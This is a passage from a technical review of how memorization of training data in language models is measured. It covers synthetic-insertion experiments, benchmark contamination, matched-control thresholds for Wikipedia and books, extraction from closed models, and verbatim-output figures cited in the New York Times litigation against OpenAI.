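The AUC would have been higher with more passages at 256 copies, even with the same model and test. An AUC measured on a released model is also an average over duplicate counts, which are usually unknown, so the test could identify a small group of passages almost perfectly and still have an AUC near 0.6.

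### Biographies and what the tester already knows

Each synthetic biography gives a name followed by a nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, email address, occupation and UUID. Wei and colleagues varied how much of the biography the prompt contained. In the easiest test, the model received the whole biography except for one detail and chose among candidates for that detail. In other tests, it received everything before the detail, only the name and nationality, or only the name.

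Attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens succeeded almost 100% of the time at 16 copies when the prompt gave the most context, but much less often when it gave only the name. With the same prompt, choosing the detail from a list worked better than generating it.

A model can get some of these answers right without memorizing them. Even the standard models could often produce a nationality from a name, because names are more common in some countries than others, and a nationality makes some birthplaces and universities more likely. The researchers drew the birth dates, email addresses and UUIDs at random, so these should be better tests. But the address in their sample biography is just the person's first name at gmail.com, so a model might sometimes guess an address like it. The multiple-choice test for emails reduces this problem somewhat, because all 15 candidates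 look much alike. On heavily repeated biographies, the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens still chose the right address 86% of the time.

Results also varied by detail. When the prompt gave only the name and nationality, later details were usually harder to extract, probably because the prompt skipped more of the text that had come before them in training. Email addresses and UUIDs were exceptions. Occupation was unusually difficult. With this prompt, the models chose the right one less than half the time, even at insertion counts where they chose most other details almost perfectly. Testing whether one fact from a document can be recovered therefore doesn't establish whether the others can be.

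The UUIDs are the clearest example of how testing with only one prompt can make it seem that a model hasn't memorized something when it has. The models could pick the right UUID from a list, and they could write it out in full when the prompt contained the rest of the biography. When the prompt contained only the name, they continued with a generic statement instead.

### Usernames and personalities in chats

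The chats test for a less direct leak. In the source dataset, two people talk while each plays a character with a short written description, such as someone who loves dancing and hates country music. Wei and colleagues gave one speaker in each chat a random username like FloodBassoon371 and inserted the chats into the training data without the descriptions. They tested whether the models could connect the username to the description.

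The models did little better than guessing when choosing among ten descriptions for a given username, but sometimes did much better when choosing among ten usernames for a given description. The best result was 34%, against 10% by chance, from the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, for chats with 64 copies. This is the highest of many results across models, prompts and counts, so it may make the method look somewhat better than it is, but a gap of 24 points is large.

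One reason the link is visible in only one direction may be that the two tests make different comparisons with the same kind of score. Suppose a grid has ten usernames down the side and ten descriptions along the top, and each cell holds the log-likelihood of a description after a username. The test that starts from a username picks the highest value in a row. This compares ten different descriptions, so one made of common phrases can win whatever the username is. The test that starts from a description picks the highest value in a column, where the scored text is always the same, so its general predictability cancels out. This can't be the full explanation, because the researchers also tried scoring rules that correct for predictability and still describe the results for descriptions as close to guessing.

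As the models memorized a chat more strongly, they gave the matching description a lower likelihood. A tester using plain loss on the descriptions would therefore have concluded that the models had learned less about the users whose chats they had memorized best. The description is written in a different style from the chat, and a model that has memorized a user's exact words may give those words a higher probability instead.

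### Faults that the controls exposed

The test questions caused more trouble than any other kind of text, and the controls show why.

WinoGrande questions come in pairs with opposite answers. For example, one sentence might say that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and its partner that it is too small, which changes the answer from "trophy" to "suitcase". Wei and colleagues inserted only one sentence from each pair. The models did worse on the partners of inserted sentences than on pairs they had never seen, presumably because they had learned to connect most of the same words with the other answer. Memorization lowered accuracy here, which can be detected only by comparison with the unseen pairs.

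Additional copies also lowered accuracy when the questions listed options in training but had a blank in the test. Training on some questions from a test generally did little to improve accuracy on the others. Accuracy on these zero-copy questions stayed level or fell, except for small gains on PopQA and in some HellaSwag settings.

ELLie had a worse fault, because many of its questions share a first sentence and differ only in the second. It tests whether a model can work out words that a sentence leaves unsaid, as in "Anna ordered soup and Tom a salad", where Tom also ordered something. The standard models scored close to 0%, while the perturbed models scored above 50% even on questions with no copies. This may not show general learning, since a model may have seen the first sentence of a "zero-copy" question 16 times as part of another question. The researchers missed this overlap when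 they checked for duplicates, and they conclude that ELLie can't be used to study the effect of copies.

Comparison with the standard twin revealed that the leak had made the zero-copy questions useless as a control. For the biographies, the shared template made the comparison with the twin misleading, and the zero-copy texts corrected the error. With only one of the two controls, the experiment would have given a misleading result for either the questions or the biographies.

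Even the models that had never seen MUNCH scored above 96% on it, which left almost no room for accuracy to rise, so Wei and colleagues also measured the loss. The perturbed models' accuracy did improve slightly on sentences with more than 16 copies.

The 2026 version of their appendix also corrects the definition of acc_norm to match the one in EleutherAI's account.

### The same facts in different words

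The experiments so far repeat a text word for word. To test whether models also memorize facts when the wording varies, Wei and colleagues trained two more models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens. They used GPT-4.1 mini to rewrite the biographies and the MMLU questions for these models. A biography that would have had 16 identical copies had 16 different versions instead, and a program checked that every version still contained all the person's details.

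When the prompt contained everything except one detail, the larger model trained on identical copies chose that detail correctly 100% of the time, and the larger model trained on paraphrases did so 89% of the time. When the prompt contained only the name, the model trained on paraphrases was more accurate at high insertion counts, though this depended on the format, and generation recovered nothing from the smaller model trained on paraphrases.

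A likely explanation is that identical copies teach a model to continue one particular string, which works best when the prompt repeats that string, while varied copies teach it to connect the person with the fact in any wording. This matters for privacy audits because someone looking for personal information usually has a name and not the exact document it appeared in. Exact-match tests measure whether the model can continue the string, so they can miss a fact that it has connected with the person.

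On MMLU, by contrast, models trained on reworded questions scored at chance on the originals. The researchers conclude that what the models learned didn't transfer to the original questions.

It is hard to tell from this test whether a model learned the answers from the paraphrases, because the model has to give the letter of an answer. The standard 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens gets only 28% of MMLU questions right, where guessing gets 25%. A model that can barely use lettered options could have learned the answers and still score at chance. Scoring the text of the answers instead might show whether it learned them.

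### The size of the corpus

On nearly every test, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies in models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and recommend it, along with removing duplicates, to reduce risk.

The copies are further apart in the larger corpus. Training on 100 billion tokens takes 48,000 weight updates, so a text with 16 copies appears about once every 3,000 updates. With 500 billion tokens, it appears about once every 15,000 updates, with five times as much other text in between.

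Hubble makes the stronger claim that the frequency of a text relative to the size of the corpus *determines* the risk of memorization. Two corpus sizes can show the direction of the effect, but not that the ratio alone determines the risk. A direct test would compare texts with the same ratio in corpora of different sizes. Hubble has a pair that comes close, since 4 copies in 100 billion tokens is one per 25 billion and 16 copies in 500 billion is one per 31 billion, but it doesn't make that comparison.

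*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt and colleagues, 2025) had already reported dilution for benchmark questions. According to *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026), the earlier study used seven multiple-choice benchmarks and models with up to 1.6 billion weights, and inserted different parts of a test into the same training run different numbers of times. Accuracy rose predictably with model size and repetition. But when training continued long enough on plenty of new text, the benefit of the earlier contamination shrank and could even reverse.

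### MATH problems in the training data

Schaeffer and colleagues studied MATH, a test made of competition problems that require long written answers and come with worked solutions. Its 5,000 test problems total about 1.4 million tokens. They added the whole test set to web text between 0 and 3,162 times and trained a separate model for each count. The models had between 34 million and 344 million weights and trained on 20 tokens per weight, or about 6.9 billion tokens for the largest.

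They measured the loss on the official solutions, and also had the models generate solutions by greedy decoding and checked the final answers. With ten copies or fewer, the models got hardly more answers right than with none. At around 100 copies, the scores jumped almost to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero at every count they tested, because the models had memorized solutions rather than learned to solve problems.

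They also checked the scoring program, lm-evaluation-harness, by giving it the official solutions, and it marked only about 70% of them as correct. The researchers and the program's developers fixed the fault, and warn that results for this test from before 23 August 2025 may be wrong.

#### One copy and the irreducible error

The loss responded far earlier than the answers did. To judge how much one copy was worth, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses of the different model sizes:

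L(C) = E + C₀ × C^(−α)

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, and C₀ and α describe how quickly the loss falls as C grows. E is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. For models trained on no copies of the test, E was 3.594. Almost all the models that trained on even a single copy had a loss below that, so by this estimate one copy lowered the loss more than any amount of additional training on clean web text would. With 316 copies, E was 0.0347.

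The loss did fall, but the comparison with unlimited computation relies on extrapolating a curve from five small models to infinite computation. An irreducible error of 3.594 nats per token would be equivalent to choosing among about 36 equally likely tokens at each step. That much uncertainty is hard to believe for a model with unlimited training, especially on mathematical solutions, which are full of standard steps and notation.

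The fall in loss may also not come from memorizing individual problems. One copy of the test gives a model 1.4 million tokens of solutions in a particular style, and learning that style would lower its loss on any MATH solution, just as Hubble's biographies lowered the loss on biographies the models had never seen. Comparing a model's loss on the inserted problems with its loss on unseen MATH problems would separate the two effects. The reworded and altered problems can't do this for the one-copy result, because the researchers scored them by their answers, and the answers were no better with one copy than with none.

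According to Schaeffer and colleagues, using several counts in one training run, as Bordt and colleagues do, takes less compute than training a model for each count but is messier. For this question, the single-run design has an advantage because its zero-copy items provide the comparison that is missing here.

They also point out that their result may contradict that of Hayes and colleagues, who found only a modest signal from text seen once. Dilution could explain much of the difference. One copy in 6.9 billion tokens is as frequent as about 15 copies in 100 billion or 73 copies in 500 billion, and in Hubble the loss clearly shows memorization at those counts. For the smallest model, trained on 0.68 billion tokens, one copy corresponds to almost 150 in 100 billion. Smaller models memorize less at a given frequency, so the conversion is rough, but one copy in one experiment is clearly not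 equivalent to one copy in the other.

The researchers tested dilution directly by training for up to 16 times as long on new web text. The loss on MATH fell in models trained on few or no copies of it, which were improving in general, and rose in models trained on many.

#### Long solutions and sampling

A memorized solution can be hundreds of tokens long, and the models had to reproduce it without deviating from the memorized text. Their recall was fragile, but this wasn't visible under greedy decoding. When Schaeffer and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 instead, scores fell by a factor of up to 40 in the heavily contaminated models and by a factor of about 2 in those with little contamination. With 316 copies, the largest model's accuracy dropped by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

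They explain this with a formula for how the loss changes along a solution. The model usually becomes surer of the text as it goes on, so the loss on token number t is roughly

E + A × t^(−α)

where E is now the loss that never goes away, A is the size of the part that does, and α is how fast it shrinks. Adding up the losses gives an approximate generation probability for a solution of T tokens:

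P(T) ≈ exp(−E(T − 1) − A/(1 − α) × (T^(1−α) − 1))

Three sets of invented values show how differently this can behave:

| Loss along the solution | 100 tokens | 400 tokens | 1,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (E = 0.02, A = 0) | 14% | 0.03% | 1 in 77 trillion |
| Slowly falling (E = 0, A = 0.1, α = 0.5) | 17% | 2.2% | 0.04% |
| Quickly falling (E = 0, A = 1, α = 2) | 37% | 37% | 37% |

If any fixed loss per token remains, the probability of reproducing a solution exactly shrinks exponentially with its length. If the loss falls slowly toward zero, long solutions are still unlikely, but much less so. If it falls quickly enough (α above 1), nearly all the risk of an error is in the first few tokens, and a model that gets past them will probably finish. The researchers associate this last pattern with high contamination. Depending on how a model memorized the texts, it can therefore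 fail to produce a short one more often than a long one, so testing a single suffix length measures memorization incompletely.

### Whether early text is forgotten

Wei and colleagues also varied when the copies appeared in training. They trained six 1-billion-weight models on 100 billion tokens, inserting the texts only during one half or one quarter of training. The tests detected no memorization at the end of training when the texts were inserted in the first quarter, but a model that received them in the last quarter memorized more than one that received the same copies throughout.

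Checkpoints saved every 2,000 updates show that memorization of Wikipedia passages and paraphrase pairs with 256 copies rose while the copies were being inserted, peaked when the insertions stopped and then declined. The researchers conclude that models can forget text that stops appearing in training. They describe this forgetting as a form of privacy and recommend placing sensitive data early in training.

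The decline is well supported, and comparing one quarter with another is fair because each model received the copies at the same density. Comparing the last quarter with the whole of training is harder to interpret. A text with 256 copies appeared about every 47 updates when they were all in one quarter and about every 188 when they were spread out, so the stronger memorization could come from closer spacing as well as from recency. The learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the weights, also fell throughout training. Early texts were followed by 36,000 more updates, many of them large, and a different learning-rate schedule could give a different rate of forgetting.

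These tests show only that the text no longer affects the loss, the choices or the output under the prompts the researchers used, which isn't enough to say that the model has forgotten it. With the UUIDs, the same kind of test found nothing when the prompt was a name, even though the full number was still in the model. Wei and colleagues say that their basic tests give only lower bounds. A loss that has returned to normal is better evidence of forgetting than a failed generation, because the tester doesn't have to find the right prompt, but it still describes only the model's current predictions. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Duan, Khona and colleagues, which found that memorized sequences can persist when they are not obvious in the finished model and become detectable later.

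The fine-tuning results on MATH raise a similar doubt. After Schaeffer and colleagues trained their models further on MATH's separate training problems, loss on the test problems rose in models that had seen more than ten copies of the test, while loss on altered problems fell in 14 of 17 cases. The models were getting better at this kind of text, but their advantage on the memorized solutions was shrinking. We can't tell from the higher loss whether the solutions are gone from the weights or have only become harder to retrieve.

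The timing experiments also used only the smaller Hubble size. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Tirumala and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models forget less during training. Placing sensitive data early in training may therefore protect it less in the larger models people use. A developer who needs a model to contain none of the data has to leave it out of the training set.

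## Measurements on released models and the problem of predictable text

Wei and colleagues knew how many times each inserted text occurred in Hubble's training data, and they had a twin model trained without those texts. For most released models, an outside tester has neither the counts nor a twin model. Developers rarely publish their training data, and training a second 70-billion-weight model just to leave out one novel is impractical. When such a model completes a passage correctly, the tester needs another way to estimate whether it would have done so without training on the passage.

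Some text is easy to complete without memorizing it. Wikipedia has thousands of short articles on insects that begin almost identically. After the name of a longhorn beetle and the words "is a species of beetle in the", a model will probably write "family Cerambycidae. It was described by". It could do this even for a species discovered after the model's training ended, but it couldn't supply the biologist's name and the year that come next. A test that stops after ten tokens might therefore mistakenly count the article as memorized, while one that continues for 50 tokens would not.

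### The matched comparison step by step

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues deal with this by running the same test on similar text that the model cannot have memorized. Their matched comparison has five steps:

1. Choose the passages to test, called candidates, and collect controls that match them in source, format and length but were not in the training data. For Wikipedia, these can be articles written after the training data were collected.
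2. Fix the model, the prompts, the decoding method and the score in advance, and score both groups in exactly the same way. The score can be an exact match under greedy decoding or the generation probability of the suffix.
3. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate and use the controls' scores to set a threshold that only this share of non-members should exceed.
4. Count a candidate as memorized only if its score is above the threshold.
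5. To estimate how common memorization is, subtract the false-positive rate from the share of candidates above the threshold.

If 6% of the candidates are above the threshold and the false-positive rate is 1%, the estimate is 5%. Cooper and colleagues call this the calibrated memorization rate.

Anything that makes a passage easy to produce without memorization, such as stock phrases or hints in the prompt, also raises the controls' scores and therefore the threshold. Hints in the prompt can be a serious problem. In 2024, Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorized if a computer search can find a prompt shorter than the text that makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues tried a slightly relaxed version of this rule on Llama 2 13B. They found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't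 take." But they also found a 22-token prompt, containing several words of the target text, for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. This test therefore can't establish that the model memorized Gretzky's line, although it may well have.

### The conformal p-value and the number of controls

To judge whether a candidate's score is unusually high, the tester ranks it among the controls. With N controls, the p-value is

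p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) ÷ (N + 1)

If one of nine controls scores higher than the candidate, the p-value is 2/10, or 0.2. If the candidate scores higher than all nine, the p-value is 0.1, the lowest possible with nine controls.

Statisticians call this a conformal test. It assumes that a non-member candidate's score would come from the same distribution as the controls' scores. Each of the ten scores would then be equally likely to be the highest, so a non-member would rank first one time in ten by chance. The test doesn't assume a particular shape for the distribution, whereas LiRA fits bell curves to the scores.

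For the same reason, a tester with 5,000 controls cannot certify a false-positive rate below about 0.02%. A non-member would rank first among the 5,001 scores one time in 5,001. The test uses only ranks, so the p-value is still 0.02% even if the candidate's generation probability is a billion times higher than that of any control. Certifying a rate of one in a million would require 999,999 controls.

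For a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold with 5,000 controls is the fifth-highest control score, which gives a certified rate of 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%. This rate is an average over the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. For 95% of those sets, the true false-positive rate would be between about 0.03% and 0.2%.

The guarantee also applies to each candidate separately. If a tester checks 5,000 passages and none of them was in the training data, about five will still pass at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of candidates. To keep the chance of any false claim below 5%, the tester would need about 100,000 controls.

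### OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, so they could confirm which articles the data included. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data end, and 5,000 controls from articles dated 2024. Each passage consisted of a 50-token prefix and a suffix of 10 or 50 tokens.

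| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Members that greedy decoding reproduced exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Floor as a share of the member rate | about 24% | about 5% |

The false-positive floor is the rate at which the same test would flag text that the model can't have memorized. With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 377 of the 5,000 members, and general predictability alone would account for about 92 of them. So about 24% of the apparent extraction is not evidence of memorization, though it's impossible to tell from this comparison which matches those are.

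With 50-token suffixes, only one control matched, and it turned out to contain text from before the training cutoff. Nearly all the matches at this length are therefore evidence of memorization. With one-token suffixes, the model produced the correct token for 65% of members and 58% of controls.

Using generation probability as the score, Cooper and colleagues could hold the false-positive rate at about 0.1% for both suffix lengths, and they then found more memorization with the longer suffixes. The calibrated memorization rate was 2.64% for 50 tokens and 1.06% for 10. A 10-token suffix needed a probability above 95% to count as memorized, because the model could predict many control suffixes almost as confidently, while a 50-token suffix needed a probability of only about 1 in 110,000. The match rate exceeds the floor by more for short suffixes, by 5.7 percentage points for 10 tokens and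 0.7 for 50, but these differences come from tests with very different false-positive rates.

Larger models predict unseen text better, so a comparison of model sizes needs a separate threshold for each model. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, the calibrated rate for 50-token suffixes was 2.74% for the 7-billion-weight model, 3.68% for the 13-billion one and 3.70% for the 32-billion one. These figures come from sampling over the whole vocabulary, after removing contaminated controls. The two larger models were indistinguishable at this setting, but at a false-positive rate of 10% the 32-billion-weight model was clearly ahead, at 23.2% against 19.8%.

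#### Errors in the controls

A check of the controls found 12 passages from 2024 articles that contained older text. Ten of these were among the highest-scoring controls and raised the threshold. At the strictest false-positive rate, 0.02%, removing all 12 increased the calibrated rate from 0.44% to 3.06%. Contaminated controls make the test more conservative, and here a few caused it to miss most of the memorization it could otherwise detect.

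Poor matching can also cause the opposite error, flagging too many passages. This happens when the controls are harder to predict than the candidates for some unrelated reason, which sets the threshold too low. The Wikipedia experiment separates members from non-members by date, as the flawed WikiMIA benchmark did. The time gap between the groups is much shorter than in WikiMIA, but articles from 2024 may still contain more unfamiliar names and events. This could explain part of the difference in generation probability. It is less likely to explain exact 50-token matches, which require a model to get every token right.

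Sometimes no closely matched control text exists. The Sherlock Holmes stories are almost certainly in the training data, and Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, so there will be no new ones to use as controls. A tester can use other mysteries instead, but then has to report that the match is looser and qualify the claim.

### Two hundred books and fourteen models

A rate for Wikipedia as a whole doesn't tell an author how much of one book a model has memorized. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 200 books individually on 14 models with downloadable weights. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used for training. The researchers picked half of the books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular books, obscure ones and works by authors suing Meta, so the 200 books together are not representative of Books3.

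They slid a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. At each position, they used the first 50 tokens as the prefix and calculated the probability of generating the next 50. They counted a suffix as extracted using their usual probability cutoff of 0.1%, then measured coverage, the share of the book's characters in at least one extracted suffix.

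Most models had memorized little of most books. For both Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B, coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books but above 10% for many others. Coverage can differ greatly between books, as it does for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. The columns give coverage when the required probability is higher than 0.1%.

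| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

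The researchers also used Llama 3.1 70B to generate a nearly perfect copy of the entire *Harry Potter* book, starting with only the first few words of the first chapter. *Sandman Slim* did not follow the usual trend with model size. In the last column, the much smaller Pythia model has about twice the coverage of Llama 3.1 70B, though both figures are tiny.

An average over many books hides these differences. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. A model that had memorized one book in 170 completely and nothing from the others would have the same average. Copyright cases generally concern specific works, so the average is of little use to either side. The variation also makes class actions harder, because authors in the same class may have very different evidence.

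To check for false positives, the researchers ran the same procedure on text that the models should not have memorized. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that did not train on whole copyrighted books, assigned high probabilities to only four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which the model had probably learned elsewhere.

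They also tested Llama 3.1 70B on *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published in 2025. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no suffix had a probability near 0.1%. Even with longer prefixes, the most probable of about 62,000 suffixes had a probability of around 1 in 10 quadrillion. A threshold of 0.1% is therefore very cautious, and a lower one would probably find more memorized text without producing many false positives.

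### Thresholds from a later book by the same author

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues looked for that lower threshold by pairing each of four books in Llama 3.1's training data with a newer book by the same author. They used the highest generation probability in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten, as the threshold for the older one.

A newer book can quote older text, which would make the threshold far too high. The researchers therefore used the language model Claude to search the web for the origin of high-scoring passages in the newer books. They removed a passage only after a person confirmed that it came from an earlier source.

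The results for Llama 3.1 70B, again with 50-token prefixes and suffixes, were:

| Book in the training data | Newer book | Threshold | Coverage above the threshold | Coverage above 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
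| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | almost none |

A probability as low as 10⁻²¹ can be evidence of memorization because it is the product of 50 token probabilities. It corresponds to a typical probability of about 38% per token, or an average loss of 0.97 nats. Apart from quotations that the researchers removed, no 50-token passage in Dan Brown's newer novel reached this probability under the model. Passages that reached it covered more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code*.

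The test on books is therefore close to the loss probe. It compares the loss on short stretches of text with the lowest loss on similar unseen text. The stretches are short because averaging the loss over the whole book would mix the memorized passages with the rest.

The comparison has no certified false-positive rate, because overlapping windows are not independent samples and the threshold depends on a single passage in one newer control book. However, most of the coverage remains even at 100,000 times the threshold, so the main results do not depend on its exact value. Only one of the many windows in *Killer Instinct* scored above the threshold, which suggests that older books don't pass the test simply because they are older.

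The threshold also depends on the model. For the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, it was lower for all four books, ranging from 10⁻³⁶ to 10⁻²². We would expect this if the larger model is better at predicting text it has never seen.

#### Memorized text that sampling would not produce

Most of the memorized text in *The Da Vinci Code* would be practically impossible to generate by sampling. The passages that the model had at least a 95% chance of reproducing verbatim, given 100,000 attempts with each prefix, covered only 12.3% of the book, or 18.7% if small differences were allowed. A suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for the same 95% chance, according to the repeated-attempt formula, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

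Cooper and colleagues therefore propose using the term "extractable memorization" only for text whose score exceeds the threshold from the matched comparison and that someone could generate within a realistic number of attempts. The distinction is useful because it separates what training left in the model (68.5%) from what a persistent user with the right prefixes could sample from it (12.3%).

### Completing text after its removal from the training data

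In a matched comparison, high-probability generation counts as evidence that the text was in the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, show that this inference depends on what "in the training data" means. They trained GPT-2-style models with up to 2.8 billion weights and tested them on the first 50 tokens of every training document. If a model could generate the last 25 tokens from the first 25, they deleted every exact copy of that 50-token sequence from the training data. They then trained a new model from scratch on what remained.

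The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. When the researchers also deleted text that only partly matched a sequence, the figure fell to about 1%.

In a second experiment, they fine-tuned a model to complete six chosen texts without including any of them in the fine-tuning data. They built the datasets so that no run of tokens above a chosen length matched the target. One method was to train on many shorter fragments of the text. A developer could therefore pass a standard overlap check and still produce a model that outputs the text.

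Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining completions in the first experiment mainly to near-duplicates, shorter overlaps and simple patterns such as counting. If a developer deletes every software licence that begins "Copyright 2013", for example, a near-duplicate that differs only in the year stays in the data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) ran the same experiment with a 1-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, and many of the sequences that the model could complete were licences and other boilerplate.

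Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues count near-duplicates as members, so they regard most of these completions as ordinary memorization. They argue that Liu and colleagues left near-duplicates in the text they treated as unseen, so the results don't show that extraction is unreliable evidence. The fall from 40% to 1% largely supports this view. But their criticism leaves out the stricter filter, which removed many near-duplicates, and Liu and colleagues had already given much the same explanation. Liu and colleagues were criticizing the practice of defining membership by overlapping runs of tokens, and they found that successful completion and membership usually went together.

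But the disagreement has practical consequences. If one newspaper persuades a developer to remove its pages from the training data, the model may still learn a news agency's report from another site that printed it.

### Closed commercial models

The studies of OLMo and Llama used downloadable weights. A closed commercial model usually returns text without token probabilities, so testers can't use the loss probe or loss-based multiple choice. They can still use exact-match generation and lettered multiple-choice questions like those in DE-COP, though with the lettered questions they see only which option the model chose, not how strongly the model preferred it.

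Without the probabilities, the tester has to estimate how likely an output is by prompting the model repeatedly. If 1,000 attempts produce no match, the generation probability is probably below about 0.3%. That limit is far higher than the thresholds for Llama 3.1, so this kind of test would miss most of the memorized text in a book like *The Da Vinci Code*. A match can also be misleading if the service can search the web, because the model may have copied the text from a page it just retrieved.

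Researchers have nevertheless extracted memorized text from closed commercial models, including text from books, as Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe in *Extracting books from production language models*.

### Twenty-four outputs in 20 million conversations

The company that runs a commercial service can measure how often copied text appears in ordinary use, which outsiders can't do. OpenAI used such a figure in its dispute with *The New York Times* and other news publishers. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI stated in a brief filed on 23 October 2026 that its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. That is about one per 830,000 conversations. OpenAI also said that the publishers' experts had found similarly tiny rates.

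The figure may fairly describe what users usually receive, but it is a poor measure of how much the model has memorized, because most people who use a chatbot don't paste in the first half of a news article and ask for the rest. If only 2,000 of the 20 million conversations gave the model a real opportunity to reproduce an article, the same 24 outputs would be a success rate of 1.2%. We don't know the actual number of such conversations, which could be much higher or lower, so we can't convert the rate for all conversations into a rate for relevant prompts.

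A model can memorize a lot of text and still rarely copy it in its outputs. Llama 3.1 70B has memorized most of *The Da Vinci Code* by the matched comparison, yet it could answer millions of questions about cooking or spreadsheets without producing a sentence from the book. A chat service may also refuse to reproduce copyrighted text or block some outputs, which would reduce the number of copied outputs without removing the memorized text from the weights.

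The total also doesn't show how the risk is spread across works. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert claims over 10.8 million works. The 24 outputs could come from 24 different articles or from a few that the model reproduces easily. The low average for Books3 similarly hid the memorization of *1984*. A low rate can still produce many copies on a large service. At the rate OpenAI reported, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 verbatim reproductions.

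The publishers' motion concerns only whether training on their articles was lawful, so the frequency of copied outputs is one part of OpenAI's answer. The company also argues that the publishers confuse training with ChatGPT's separate web-browsing feature. Both sides have asked the judge, Sidney Stein, to decide the fair-use question without a trial. Hendrix reported on 11 November that Stein would take up the question soon, after approving the filing of 56 briefs from outside parties.

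According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, the publishers also want the court to penalize OpenAI, alleging that it deleted records of users' chats and hid for two years that it could search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their articles. If OpenAI did delete logs, and the deleted logs contained copied articles more often than the surviving ones, the rate of copying measured in a sample of the surviving logs would be too low.

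## What the measurements are lower bounds of

Two tests of the same model on the same text can report different amounts of memorization and both be right. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia text and counted more than twice as many suffixes as extracted when they used generation probability as when they used greedy decoding. Each count is a lower bound, so the true amount could be larger than both. But a result is a lower bound only if the tester has allowed for text that the model would have predicted even without training on it. Researchers also use "memorization" for at least three different quantities, and a result may be a lower bound on only one of them.

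### From one procedure to all procedures

Cooper and colleagues define an extraction procedure as a fixed combination of a model, a decoding rule, a rule for choosing prompts, a score, and a rule for deciding from the score whether to call a passage memorized. The loss probe and loss-based choice have the same parts except the decoding rule, which they don't need because they generate no text.

Call a procedure valid if it picks out a passage only when the model has memorized it. For a given set of training passages, let R be all those that at least one valid procedure would recover, and let Rₐ be those that one particular valid procedure recovers. Everything in Rₐ is also in R, so

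number of passages in Rₐ ≤ number of passages in R

This argument needs no assumptions about how the model works. A passage that fails the test is outside Rₐ but may still be in R, because another prompt or score might recover it. Researchers have found text this way that the standard probes miss.

A tester can combine procedures to raise the lower bound. If greedy decoding recovers 30 of 1,000 passages and sampling recovers 70, with 20 passages in common, the model has memorized at least 80 of them. But failed attempts can't establish an upper bound, because nobody can try every prompt.

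According to Satvaty and colleagues, the 2023 study *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* assumed that prompting with true prefixes gives an upper bound on what an attacker without the training data could extract. This is consistent with the argument above, because such an attacker can recover only part of what is recoverable in principle. But the assumption may not hold, since an unusual prompt might work on a passage where the true prefix fails.

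### Subtracting what unseen text would have scored

Real procedures are rarely valid in this strict sense. Suppose a model has memorized a share r of the passages. The procedure detects a share t of those, and it also wrongly flags a share f of the passages that the model has not memorized. The share it reports is then

g = r × t + (1 − r) × f

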